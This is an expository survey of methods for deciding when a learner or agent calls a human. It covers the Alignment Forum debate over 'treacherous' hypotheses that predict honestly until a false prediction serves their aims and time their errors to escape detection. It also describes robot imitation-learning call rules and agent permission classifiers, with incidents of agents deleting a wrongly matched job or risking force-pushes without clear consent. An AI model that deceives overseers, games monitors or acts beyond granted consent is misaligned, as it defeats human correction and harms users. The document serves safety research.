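A long exchange on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, centred on that awkward case. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2021), offered the imitator as an answer to the danger that a search for a good predictor may turn up a program with aims of its own. Such a program predicts well until a false prediction would serve those aims. The participants called it a treacherous or malign hypothesis. If the imitator also keeps the true model, the two will disagree when the treacherous one makes its false prediction, and the imitator will call on the human.

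In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano asked how many calls this could take. He imagined N hypotheses about a human, one true and the rest bad, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. At one unknown decision, all the bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and only the true one differs. At every other decision, a single bad hypothesis is wrong and all the others are right. The system therefore always sees one hypothesis disagreeing with the rest. It can't tell whether that hypothesis is the only one that is right or the only one that is wrong, so it has to call every time. Most of these calls eliminate just one hypothesis.

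If N models start with equal weights, the true one has a starting weight p of 1/N, so the number of calls grows as 1/p. Christiano thought that p for a real person was probably below 2^(−10^14), which would give 1/p at least about thirty trillion digits.

Cohen accepted the conclusion and added that his own bound was worse, but he found the situation "pretty preposterous" in practice. He argued that if the system were shown a paragraph of text, at least half of the models with more weight than the true one would have predicted something else. As long as answers keep ruling out large fractions of these models, the number of calls grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Christiano replied that this phase must end if any treacherous hypotheses exist, since a competent one would err very rarely. He also wanted Cohen to formalize the argument, because the published theorem does not contain it.

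Raising α would reduce the calls, but Koen Holtman showed in the same thread that it can also prevent a call that is needed. In his example, ten billion candidate models have equal weights, and all but the true one will turn on the operator at the same moment. With α = 10⁻⁴, the imitator keeps 10,000 models, and the chance that the true model is among them is one in a million. If it isn't, the kept models agree, so θ is zero and the imitator doesn't call. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the imitator keeps all ten billion, and the true model's disagreement with the rest forces a call. This fits the guarantee of 1 − α/w, which gives 90% at the lower α and no assurance at the higher one.

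#### Kosoy's rule

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, proposed a different rule that needs far fewer calls. She simplified the problem to two actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that make definite predictions. The designer must know two numbers:

- δ, a lower limit on the starting weight of the true hypothesis. The system discards anything lighter at the outset.
- ε, an upper limit on the combined starting weight of all malign hypotheses.

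Let p₀ be the combined starting weight of the hypotheses that predict 0 and have not yet made a mistake, and let p₁ be the same for those that predict 1. The system outputs 0 if p₀ is greater than p₁ + ε or if p₁ is zero. It outputs 1 if p₁ is greater than p₀ + ε or if p₀ is zero. Otherwise, it calls on the human.

The lead of ε provides the safety. If one side leads by more than the combined weight of all the malign hypotheses, the harmless hypotheses would have produced the same output by themselves.

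While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, a call happens only if the two sides have nearly equal weight, so each answer removes about half of the surviving weight. After roughly log(1/ε) calls, the weight is down to about ε. Each later call removes at least one hypothesis, and at most about ε/δ hypotheses remain because none weighs less than δ. The total is about log(1/ε) + ε/δ calls. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.0001, that means about seven calls to reduce the weight to ε and up to a hundred or so after that.

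Kosoy's rule can ignore a minority that would trigger a call from Cohen's imitator. Suppose M1 and M2 from the worked example are certain of A, while M3 and M4 are certain of B. With α = 0.05, the imitator keeps M3, so the minimum probability of each action is zero and the imitator always calls. If the weights are starting weights and ε is 0.05, Kosoy's rule compares 0.9 with 0.1 and takes A without a call.

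The rule requires the designer to know ε. In Christiano's case, the malign hypotheses have nearly all the weight, so ε is close to 1, δ is 1/N, and ε/δ is again about N. The rule therefore doesn't help in that case, but it makes the number of calls depend on the weight of the malign hypotheses relative to the true one, and no longer on the true one's weight alone.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of calls for a Bayesian predictor and a human who always gives the same answer. For a human whose answers vary, he expected something like (ε/δ)², because a malign hypothesis could then shift the probabilities slightly without making a definite mistake. Cohen was less sure that the result would extend easily to this case, since probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to infinity. Kosoy had also pointed out a gap in the safety assumption, which is that a sequence of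 actions may be dangerous even if each came from a different harmless hypothesis.

#### How large is ε/δ?

The remaining disagreement is mostly about the size of that ratio. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that it is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more, which would require far more calls than people could answer. The learners under discussion halve a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program length. He argued that if a model of a person takes a trillion bits, it would not be surprising if an honest model needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one.

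Cohen expected the opposite, that the honest program would be shorter. A treacherous program has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it, so he thought the part that works out the truth should be shorter than the whole. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and run it. He added that if Cohen were right, the apparatus would be unnecessary, since the simplest model would already be honest. Cohen said that this was his main view and that he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

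They also disagreed about how treacherous hypotheses would time their errors. Cohen expected many hypotheses to err together, because some moments offer more to gain than others, and one call would then expose them all. Spreading the errors out would make people less willing to answer calls, but no single hypothesis would gain from contributing to that. Christiano thought a competent hypothesis would avoid moments when many others err, because a call would be nearly certain. This assumes that the hypothesis can foresee calls. He reasoned that if there are a billion such hypotheses and people can answer only a billion calls, the system should expect at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows.

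Even if the number of calls is acceptable, the method might need too much computation. Christiano expected efficient learning methods to run one hypothesis most of the time, so running enough of them to compare could multiply the computation for each prediction by ε/δ. Kosoy thought that efficient methods could probably consider several plausible hypotheses at once, but she described her ideas for doing this with neural networks as speculation. Vlad Mikulik worried that the models in such an approximation would make the same errors, and michaelcohen replied that he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Christiano's last open question was whether a system can safely wait for the human's answer.

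#### Why the worst case does not go away

Mathematical work on noisy experts supports Christiano's view of the worst case. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues study a learner that tries to give the expert's most likely answer. It calls the expert when the gap in probability between its two leading answers is small relative to the disagreement among models that fit her past answers. An expert who is about equally likely to give either of two answers can therefore cause many calls, whereas Cohen's imitator would learn how often she gives each answer and stop calling.

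The number of calls in their analysis depends on the eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest run of cases in which each new case shows that some model is wrong, even though that model nearly matched the truth on all the earlier cases. For a list of N models it can be as large as N − 1, and Christiano's example is built to produce such a run. The learner's errors grow only with the logarithm of N when the expert always has a clear preference. Sekhari and colleagues also prove a lower bound in terms of a closely related quantity, so no rule for when to call can keep errors that low in every case and avoid this kind of dependence.

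The prospects are better outside the worst case. A family of linear functions of d features contains infinitely many models, yet its eluder dimension is only about d. If the cases come independently from one fixed distribution, a smaller quantity replaces the eluder dimension. This gives some support to Cohen's intuition, because the length of the list matters less than how the models on it differ. It doesn't settle the argument about treacherous hypotheses, which would differ strategically.

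### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

All these methods try to act as the expert would. Other researchers focus on harm instead and ask whether a learner can avoid irreparable mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this question in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They don't use a posterior, because computing one is often impractical and the true description may not be among the candidates.

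On each step, their agent sees an input and either acts or calls the expert (the "mentor"). Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and multiplying these chances gives the overall chance of survival. Regret is the expert's overall chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never observes the chances, so all its evidence comes from calls.

The expert follows a fixed rule that gives one action for each input. The rule may be imperfect, but it must satisfy a condition Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the agent faces input x and copies the expert's action at x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe may differ from the chance under the expert's action at x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. On the file server, permission to delete one scratch folder should be a good guide to whether a nearly identical one can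 be deleted. The condition would fail if the distance measure put scratch folders close to home directories.

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent calls the expert tends to zero, the worst-case regret tends to 1, so the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the expert would have avoided. Their proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 calls, with L equal to 1. At least 9,000 sections never receive a call, so the agent has to guess there. It guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the expert's is 100%.

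The way out is to restrict what the expert might be like. The agent must know a family of rules that contains the expert's, which is a form of realizability, though the family can be infinite. The proof works if the family has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated in any one place. It also works for any sequence of inputs if the family meets a stricter limit, a finite Littlestone dimension. The algorithm then makes both kinds of call:

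- Random calls, with a fixed probability on every step, supply the data for weighting the rules in the family. This keeps the number of mistakes low.
- Triggered calls happen if the current input is far from every earlier input at which the expert chose the action that the agent now proposes. This keeps the cost of each mistake low.

With n features in the input and T steps in total, regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of calls grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the total regret and the share of steps with a call therefore tend to zero, but slowly when there are many features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps allow about 100,000 calls with one feature and about 720,000 with ten, so an agent with ten features would still call on most steps. The result shows that safe learning is possible under these assumptions, but it doesn't yet give a practical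 limit on the number of calls.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) wanted the agent to do better than its expert. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect reward, and most of its theory assumes either that fatal mistakes can't happen or that the agent can start again after them. Kosoy allows traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can get. Suppose one button gives a reward forever and another ends all reward. If the agent doesn't know which is which, no learning method lets it find out safely, so it needs somebody who knows.

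The expert, here called the advisor, has to meet two conditions in every state. She never takes an action that leads into a trap, and she takes the best long-term action with a probability above some small number ε. Kosoy calls such an advisor ε-sane. This ε is unrelated to the one in Kosoy's later rule. An ε-sane advisor can be quite bad at the job. If no action leads to a trap, an advisor who picks actions at random qualifies, and an agent that always called on her would perform badly.

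Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor. At the start of each time interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, and then follows the best plan for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If they all do, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters a trap, and the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it calls the advisor. The agent updates the posterior after every step, since the world's response is informative even when the agent acts alone, and it discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a cut-off. If it discards the hypothesis it is following, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, or calls the advisor if no action passes.

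Kosoy proves that, for a patient enough agent, regret, measured as lost reward on a scale from 0 to 1, shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4). The discount factor γ is the weight given to each step's reward relative to the step before, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. The number of calls grows as the fourth root of that horizon, so making the horizon 10,000 times longer raises the number of calls only about tenfold. Both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses N as N^1.5 times a logarithmic factor. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

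On the forum, Cohen asked what would happen if the advisor had a one-in-a-billion chance of walking into a trap. The published proof assumes that the chance is exactly zero. Kosoy said she could extend the proof to a small known chance. She said it needed the stronger assumption because she was aiming for near-optimal performance, a more ambitious goal that the advisor doesn't achieve. Cohen's imitator needs no such limit on its expert's mistakes, but it only aims to match the expert.

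Plaut and colleagues model the expert as responding only to the current input, and Kosoy models the advisor as responding only to the current state of the world. Neither model fits a supervisor who gets tired from answering calls, unless the input or the state includes how tired she is.

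## Call rules for robots and vehicles

A robot's mistake changes the situation it faces next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one X-ray doesn't affect the next X-ray. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver who stays in the middle of the lane. If the car drifts half a metre to the right, it steers less accurately because the recordings hardly cover that position, so it drifts further. Training on recordings alone, known as behavioural cloning, gives the car few examples of how to recover. Calling a human can therefore prevent an accident and also supply examples from situations the robot reaches only through its own errors.

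Continuous action also makes calls harder to answer. A car may adjust its steering ten times a second, and nobody can take the wheel for a tenth of a second. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, point out that the person must stop other work, take control and understand the situation before she can help. They write L for the time one switch of control takes, measured in robot actions, and define the burden on the human as

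L × (number of switches) + (number of human actions).

Ten two-action takeovers involve 20 switches and a burden of 20L + 20. Two ten-action takeovers involve four switches and a burden of 4L + 20. If L is 10, the burdens are 220 and 60, although the human takes 20 actions in both cases.

### From constant answers to measured doubt

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), introduced by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell in 2011, supplies the missing examples of recovery. The robot acts, the expert states at every step what she would have done, and the robot retrains on all her answers so far. The robot carries out the expert's action with probability β and its own action otherwise, and β usually falls from one round of training to the next. This choice is random regardless of danger, so the robot may carry out a terrible action even though the expert has just given a better one.

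DAgger also works poorly with human experts. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) tested it on a driving task. β, the share of steps on which the car followed the human, started at 0.85 and shrank by the same factor each round, reaching 0.44 by the fifth. A steering wheel that works only some of the time seems to respond late, and people change how they steer to compensate. The car then learns from the distorted steering.

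SafeDAgger, by Zhang and Cho, reduced the number of answers needed from the expert. It trains a second network to predict whether the robot's action will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold, and the robot calls the expert only when the network predicts that it will. This resembles two-stage learning to defer, except that the second network predicts whether the robot will depart from the expert rather than whether the expert will be right.

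Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) objected in *EnsembleDAgger* that one threshold can't suit every situation. A small steering error next to a wall may cause a crash, while a larger one on an open road may be harmless. They trained several networks on the same task, called an ensemble, and measured doubt by the variance of the actions the networks proposed. The networks tend to agree in situations like those in the training data and disagree elsewhere. Their variance is a rough substitute for the disagreement between hypotheses that Cohen's imitator calculates exactly. The robot may act only if the variance is below a limit and the networks' average proposal is close enough to the expert's action.

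In a test on a simulated pendulum, Menda and colleagues set each condition to approve the same share of all possible states. The doubt condition approved states near the training data. The distance condition approved scattered states, some of them dangerous, where the networks matched the expert by luck. In a second test, on a simulated running robot, the doubt condition produced a better robot for the same loss of performance during training. Using both conditions made training safer still.

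The combination doesn't save the expert any work, however. She has to act when doubt is high, and when it is low the robot still needs her action for the comparison. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the expert in this method as supplying an action at every step. The experts in both tests were computer programs, so this took no human effort. With a person on call, only the doubt condition can reduce the number of calls.

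### One threshold or two

A rule with a single threshold can switch back and forth between the robot and the human when the estimated error hovers around that threshold. LazyDAgger uses a second, lower threshold for ending the call. In this invented trace, a call starts when the estimated error reaches 0.5, and the rule with two thresholds ends it only after the error has fallen below 0.2. R means the robot acts, and H means the human does.

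| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated error | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One threshold | R | H | R | H | R | H | R | R | R | R |
| Two thresholds | R | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | R | R |

With one threshold, control switches six times and the human acts for three steps, so the burden is 6L + 3. With two thresholds, control switches twice and the human acts for seven steps, so the burden is 2L + 7. If a step lasts one second and a switch takes five (L = 5), the totals are 33 and 17 seconds. The burdens are equal when a switch takes one second. The errors in the trace are the same under both rules, although in practice a longer takeover would change where the robot ends up.

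LazyDAgger also improves the measurement used to decide when to end the call. While the human is in control, the robot can compare its proposed action with hers, so it doesn't need the second network's prediction. During training, the method adds small random disturbances to her actions, which produces more examples of recovery.

Hoque and colleagues tested the two rules on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth, with a person on call and no further learning. LazyDAgger succeeded in eight of ten attempts and SafeDAgger in two of ten. LazyDAgger needed fewer switches than SafeDAgger (21 against 53) but more human actions (43 against 34), so its burden was lower whenever a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as a human action. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot did not call the person when its action was far from the human's. The second threshold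 can't fix this, because it only affects when a call ends.

The robot in this method can pause while the human takes over, which a moving car cannot do. If a driver needs five seconds to take control, the call has to come at least five seconds before the danger.

### Letting the human decide when to step in

HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) came out three years before LazyDAgger and also avoids rapid switching, but does so by letting the human decide when to switch. She watches the robot, takes over when she judges the situation unsafe, and keeps full control until she hands it back. The robot trains only on the initial demonstrations and on what she does during these takeovers.

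Kelly and colleagues had a car weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. Every method started with 10,000 human actions and collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger's road-departure and collision rates fell faster and more steadily than those of DAgger or behavioural cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the human driver had the least control. They suspected that the apparent steering delay had made the driver's responses worse, but did not test this separately.

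HG-DAgger requires a person to watch constantly, which people find hard to sustain. It is also unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly. Kelly and colleagues therefore used the takeovers to learn a doubt threshold. They recorded the ensemble's doubt whenever the human stepped in and averaged the last quarter of the record, since those takeovers involved the best-trained networks. They used the threshold to judge which situations the finished robot could handle. If the robot instead used it to decide when to call a human, it would miss some of the takeovers from which the threshold was calculated. For example, if the last quarter contained three takeovers with doubts of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the threshold would be 0.4, and the robot would not have called in the first two.

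### Call rules from 2025 and 2026

A threshold on doubt is hard to choose because a variance of 0.3 means little to the person setting it. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer choose the sensitivity instead, which is the share of would-be failures on which the robot calls a human. When the robot calls, it shows its plan to the human, who approves or corrects it. The method uses these answers to estimate how often plans fail at each level of doubt, and adjusts the threshold accordingly.

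If the robot called only when in doubt, it would never learn how often its confident plans fail, so the method adds random calls. Suppose the target is to catch 90% of failures and the robot makes a random call on 20% of decisions. The threshold then has to catch 87.5% of failures, because random calls catch a fifth of the rest, or 2.5%. In a test on handwritten digits with 10% random calls, the method called on 89.9% of the digits it would have misclassified, against a target of 90%. But its published scores imply that it also called on about 45% of the digits it would have classified correctly.

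Luijkx and colleagues then trained simulated robot arms to pack objects and sort blocks from written instructions, with a program as the teacher. Their method did at least as well as SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and a simpler DAgger variant while needing fewer full demonstrations. ThriftyDAgger calls the teacher when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. The new method's advantage was clearest for objects that no training instruction had named. If the robot reached for the wrong object, the teacher could save the attempt as a correct response to a different instruction. This relabelling raised the average score on the unnamed objects by 62%, partly because some of them had been in view during training.

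In a real assembly task, approving a plan took the human 3.7 seconds on average, and demonstrating the right action took 7.0. Including the robot's movements, a full cycle took about 37 seconds with approval and 40 with demonstration, so approval saved the human's attention more than it shortened the job. The method suits a robot that proposes one plan at a time, such as picking up a bolt, but not a robot that needs answers several times a second.

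*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) bases calls on a prediction of when the expert would step in, rather than on uncertainty. In its method, AIM, the expert supervises the first two runs. A network then learns to score the expert's actions at −1 and robot actions that differ too much from them at +1. It also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so that the robot can call before it makes the mistake. The robot calls when its next action's score would be in roughly the top 5% of scores from its own past steps.

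In a driving simulator, each method could use 2,000 steps of the expert's time. After training, AIM succeeded on 82% of test drives, close to the expert's own 84%. ThriftyDAgger, EnsembleDAgger, HG-DAgger and another human-gated method scored between 58% and 62%. On a task of navigating through four rooms, AIM reached 63% and the best of the other four reached 42%. The budget counted a step of watching the same as a step of driving, so HG-DAgger collected only about 900 expert actions in the driving test, compared with AIM's 1,900. The experts were trained networks with consistent behavior and no fatigue, and Cai and colleagues did not test AIM with people.

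The newest rule, from *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, October 2026), uses task progress and not the robot's actions. A separate model estimates from camera images how much of the written task is complete. The robot calls a human if this estimate drops sharply, as when the robot lets go of an object, or fails to rise over a longer period, as when the robot keeps missing its grip. The human then finishes the attempt, so control doesn't switch back and forth. The rule needs no adjustment when the robot retrains.

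Li and colleagues tested it on a real robot arm with human operators. These are the robot's success rates without help, before training and after two rounds. Diff-DAgger, one of the comparison methods, calls a human when the robot's proposed action fits poorly with what it has learned.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
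| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so a gap of five percentage points is a single attempt. The improvement on all four tasks is more informative than any one comparison. The rule's main weakness is that it reacts only after something has visibly gone wrong, and a stall may last several seconds before it triggers a call. That delay may be acceptable for a dropped marker but not for a car approaching a pedestrian.

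### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Disagreement within an ensemble reveals errors only if the networks err in different ways. Suppose five networks propose steering angles of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees to the right, while the expert would steer 10 degrees to the left to avoid a car cutting in. The variance is only 0.004, which suggests the answer is reliable, yet the average is 12 degrees from the expert's angle. If none of the training recordings shows a car cutting in, all five networks may have learned to ignore it. More networks trained on the same recordings would not help much.

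Cai and colleagues show such a case in their driving simulator. The car in front turned sharply and the expert saw a need to step in, but the ensemble's variance stayed below the threshold. Menda and colleagues acknowledged a related danger, that low doubt in a familiar situation permits an action of any size. They address it by comparing the action with the expert's own, but this requires an answer from the expert at every step.

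A less demanding remedy is to add a second signal from outside the ensemble. AIM's score is based on earlier differences between the robot and the expert, and Reward-DAgger's comes from a model trained on different data. Either can catch an error that the ensemble misses, though it may miss other errors.

Random calls can find shared errors without any signal. If a confident error keeps recurring and the robot makes random calls on 10% of decisions, the chance that at least one occurrence reaches the human passes 90% after 22 occurrences. This is useful if each error does little harm, but far too slow if the first one could kill somebody. The system also has to allow for having few random calls compared with triggered ones. When Luijkx and colleagues set their threshold using only the decisions the human had answered, most of the evidence came from doubtful cases, and sensitivity fell to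 0.628 against a target of 0.9. Their full method avoids this by estimating the results of the decisions that never reached the human.

### When teachers do things differently

A call rule can also fail to distinguish differences between teachers from gaps in the network's training. Suppose one driver passes an obstacle by steering 10 degrees to the left and another by steering 10 degrees to the right. A network trained to minimise the squared error will learn the average, which is to drive straight into the obstacle. With few examples, the networks in an ensemble learn different averages, so the measured uncertainty is high, but with many examples they may all converge on steering straight ahead. A rule based on distance from the expert will keep calling the human, because the average is 10 degrees away from either driver's steering and more demonstrations won't bring it closer.

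Menda and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the expert mostly has one way of acting. They also discussed networks that each predict a spread as well as an average, which helps separate variation in the data from a lack of data. A single average with a spread around it still can't represent a choice between left and right.

The model therefore has to represent several distinct actions and their probabilities, as the hypotheses of Cohen's imitator do. If each network then gives left and right equal probability, the networks agree and the robot has no reason to call. Diff-DAgger uses a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise and can learn several ways of doing a task. Its call rule should accept any way the policy has learned, but in tests by Li and colleagues it often called during attempts that were going well, especially in the early rounds.

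Recording which teacher gave each demonstration would let the model learn each style separately. Alternatively, the human could judge the robot's plan, as in Luijkx and colleagues' method, since a driver who prefers to pass on the left may still approve of passing on the right. Luijkx and colleagues left the problem of teachers who differ or make mistakes to future work, so their experiments don't show how well approval would solve it. A measure of progress also doesn't depend on style, because the marker ends up in the cup whichever way the robot grips it.

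### What the learner can infer when the human does nothing

Under HG-DAgger, the human watches the robot and can take over, which gives the learner a specific action to copy. If she doesn't step in, that is evidence that she found the robot's behaviour tolerable, but not that she would have done the same. If the robot decides when to call and nobody watches between calls, the fact that she doesn't step in is no evidence about the robot's actions, because she never saw them.

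HG-DAgger discards this evidence and trains only on the human's actions. Other methods, such as Sirius, make some use of it. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), Sirius uses the history of interventions to estimate how reliable each piece of data is, and weights it accordingly in training.

A learner should be especially careful about treating a human's silence just before a takeover as approval. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models the human as stepping in once the accumulated error exceeds her tolerance. Suppose her tolerance is 1.0 and the robot's errors on four successive steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The total is 0.8 after three steps and 1.3 after four, so she takes over only after the fourth. A learner that treated her silence as approval would copy the first three steps, even though their errors contributed to the takeover. A human with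 a higher tolerance would let even more bad steps pass before stepping in.

AIM deals with this by passing high scores back from the expert's corrections to the robot's earlier steps. A step where the expert didn't take over can then still be a reason to call if it tends to lead to a correction. When Cai and colleagues removed this part of the training, success in the driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%.

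The strength of silence as evidence that an action was acceptable also depends on whether the human is paying attention. Suppose 10% of the robot's actions are unacceptable, and she stops every one that she notices. If she notices 90% of them, about 1% of the actions she lets pass are unacceptable. If she notices half, the figure is about 5%, and if she has stopped looking, it is 10%. The learner can't determine how attentive she is from the record of takeovers alone, because fewer takeovers could mean either a better robot or a less attentive human.

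## Language-model agents that stop to ask

An agent that works on a computer may stop to ask for three reasons. The request may be unclear, as when a user writes "clean up the old files" and the agent can't tell whether she means last year's invoices too. A clear request may still need permission, because it would delete a directory that other people use. Or the agent may understand the request and have permission but doubt that it can do the work correctly, perhaps because it has never handled that kind of database.

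When an agent stops to ask, the human may provide information about what she wants, her consent, or a better answer than the agent's. The user is the authority on her own wishes and consent, so the question behind learning to defer, whether the human is more likely to be right, arises only when the agent needs a better answer.

### Lists, classifiers and the agent's own judgement

Permission is the easiest of these to write a rule for, because the rule can start from the action. Claude Code has a fixed list of actions that never need approval, such as reading and searching files. In auto mode, Anthropic also lets the agent edit files inside the project directory without a check, since the user can review those edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and edits outside that directory go to the classifier.

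The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve a bad command. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons through the commands the first stage flagged.

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works by default in a sandbox where it can read files, edit one chosen folder and run local commands, but cannot reach the network. It must request approval for anything beyond those limits, rather than for a fixed list of actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate reviewer agent answers these requests in place of the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, if the reviewer refuses, the main agent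 must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.

None of these rules catches a misunderstanding that leads to a harmless-looking action. If a user asks for a shorter introduction and the agent cuts the wrong chapter, the edit goes ahead because it stays inside the project folder. The agent must therefore decide for itself whether to stop when a request is unclear or when it doubts its ability.

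The reasons also overlap. In one of Anthropic's recorded incidents, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The request was unclear, and the job might have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic also examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, and found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't clearly authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history.

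### Setting a threshold from past cases

An agent's own judgement is hard to rely on unless somebody has measured it. An early method for doing so comes from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, who built a planner called KnowNo for robots that follow written instructions. Suppose a user tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo proceeds in four steps:

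1. A language model writes four possible actions, and the planner adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The planner keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the human, who picks an option or stops the robot.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. The designer first chooses a tolerable failure rate, say 20%. Suppose there are nine past cases, and the model gave the correct option in each of them these probabilities:

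0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10.

The method adds one to the number of cases, multiplies by the desired success rate, and rounds up if necessary. Here that gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-highest probability, 0.30. Three new requests might then turn out as follows.

| Request | Probabilities of the five options | Options kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.85, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 | 1 | Act |
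| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.55, 0.35, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 2 | Ask |
| "Put it where it goes" | 0.28, 0.24, 0.20, 0.16, 0.12 | 0 | Ask |

This works because of where the new case falls when it is ranked with the nine old ones by the probability of the correct option. If all ten come independently from the same source, the new case is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It has an 80% chance of landing in the top eight, and whenever it does, its correct option reaches the threshold. The robot then either carries out that option or shows it to the human.

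This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model rules out fewer options, so the robot asks for help more often. In tasks set in an office kitchen, the planner chose the right plan 87% of the time with both Google's PaLM-2L and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, but it needed help on 67% of the tasks with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

The 80% is an average over both new requests and possible sets of past cases. Vague requests could fail more than one time in five if plain ones fail less often, and an unlucky set of nine cases could give a poor threshold. Ren and colleagues reduced the risk from an unlucky set by using 400 cases and a stricter calculation, which meets the target for 99% of the sets a designer might draw.

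For tasks with several steps, the method scores each past task by the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food, the target success rate was 75%, and the planner got 76% of the plans right, compared with 41% if it never asked. With conformal prediction, it asked a human on 58% of the steps, while a simpler rule, which keeps adding options until their combined probability reaches a set level, asked on 72% for the same success. But the planner using conformal prediction still asked at least once in 92% of the trials.

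The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases and the human answers correctly. A threshold set in one kitchen carries no guarantee in a kitchen with different objects, or for a user who words her requests differently. The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan, not its execution. In the kitchen experiment, 87% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

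KnowNo also can't distinguish an unclear request from a weak model, since both leave several options. It doesn't check whether an action is permitted, either. A clear order to microwave the metal bowl could leave a single option, and the robot would carry it out.

### How often agents ask and users step in

Developers have started to publish figures on agents in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A Claude model sorted the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 turns, a turn being the work that the agent does before it stops. The most common were:

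- to offer a choice between approaches (35%);
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%);
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%);
- to ask for missing passwords or access (12%);
- to get approval before acting (11%).

This list doesn't include the agent's doubt about its own ability, though such doubt may explain some of the choices it offered. The agent asks more on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

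Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. But experienced users also let the agent run without approvals more often, in over 40% of sessions by their 750th session, compared with about 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, but acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so some interruptions may answer questions the agent should have asked.

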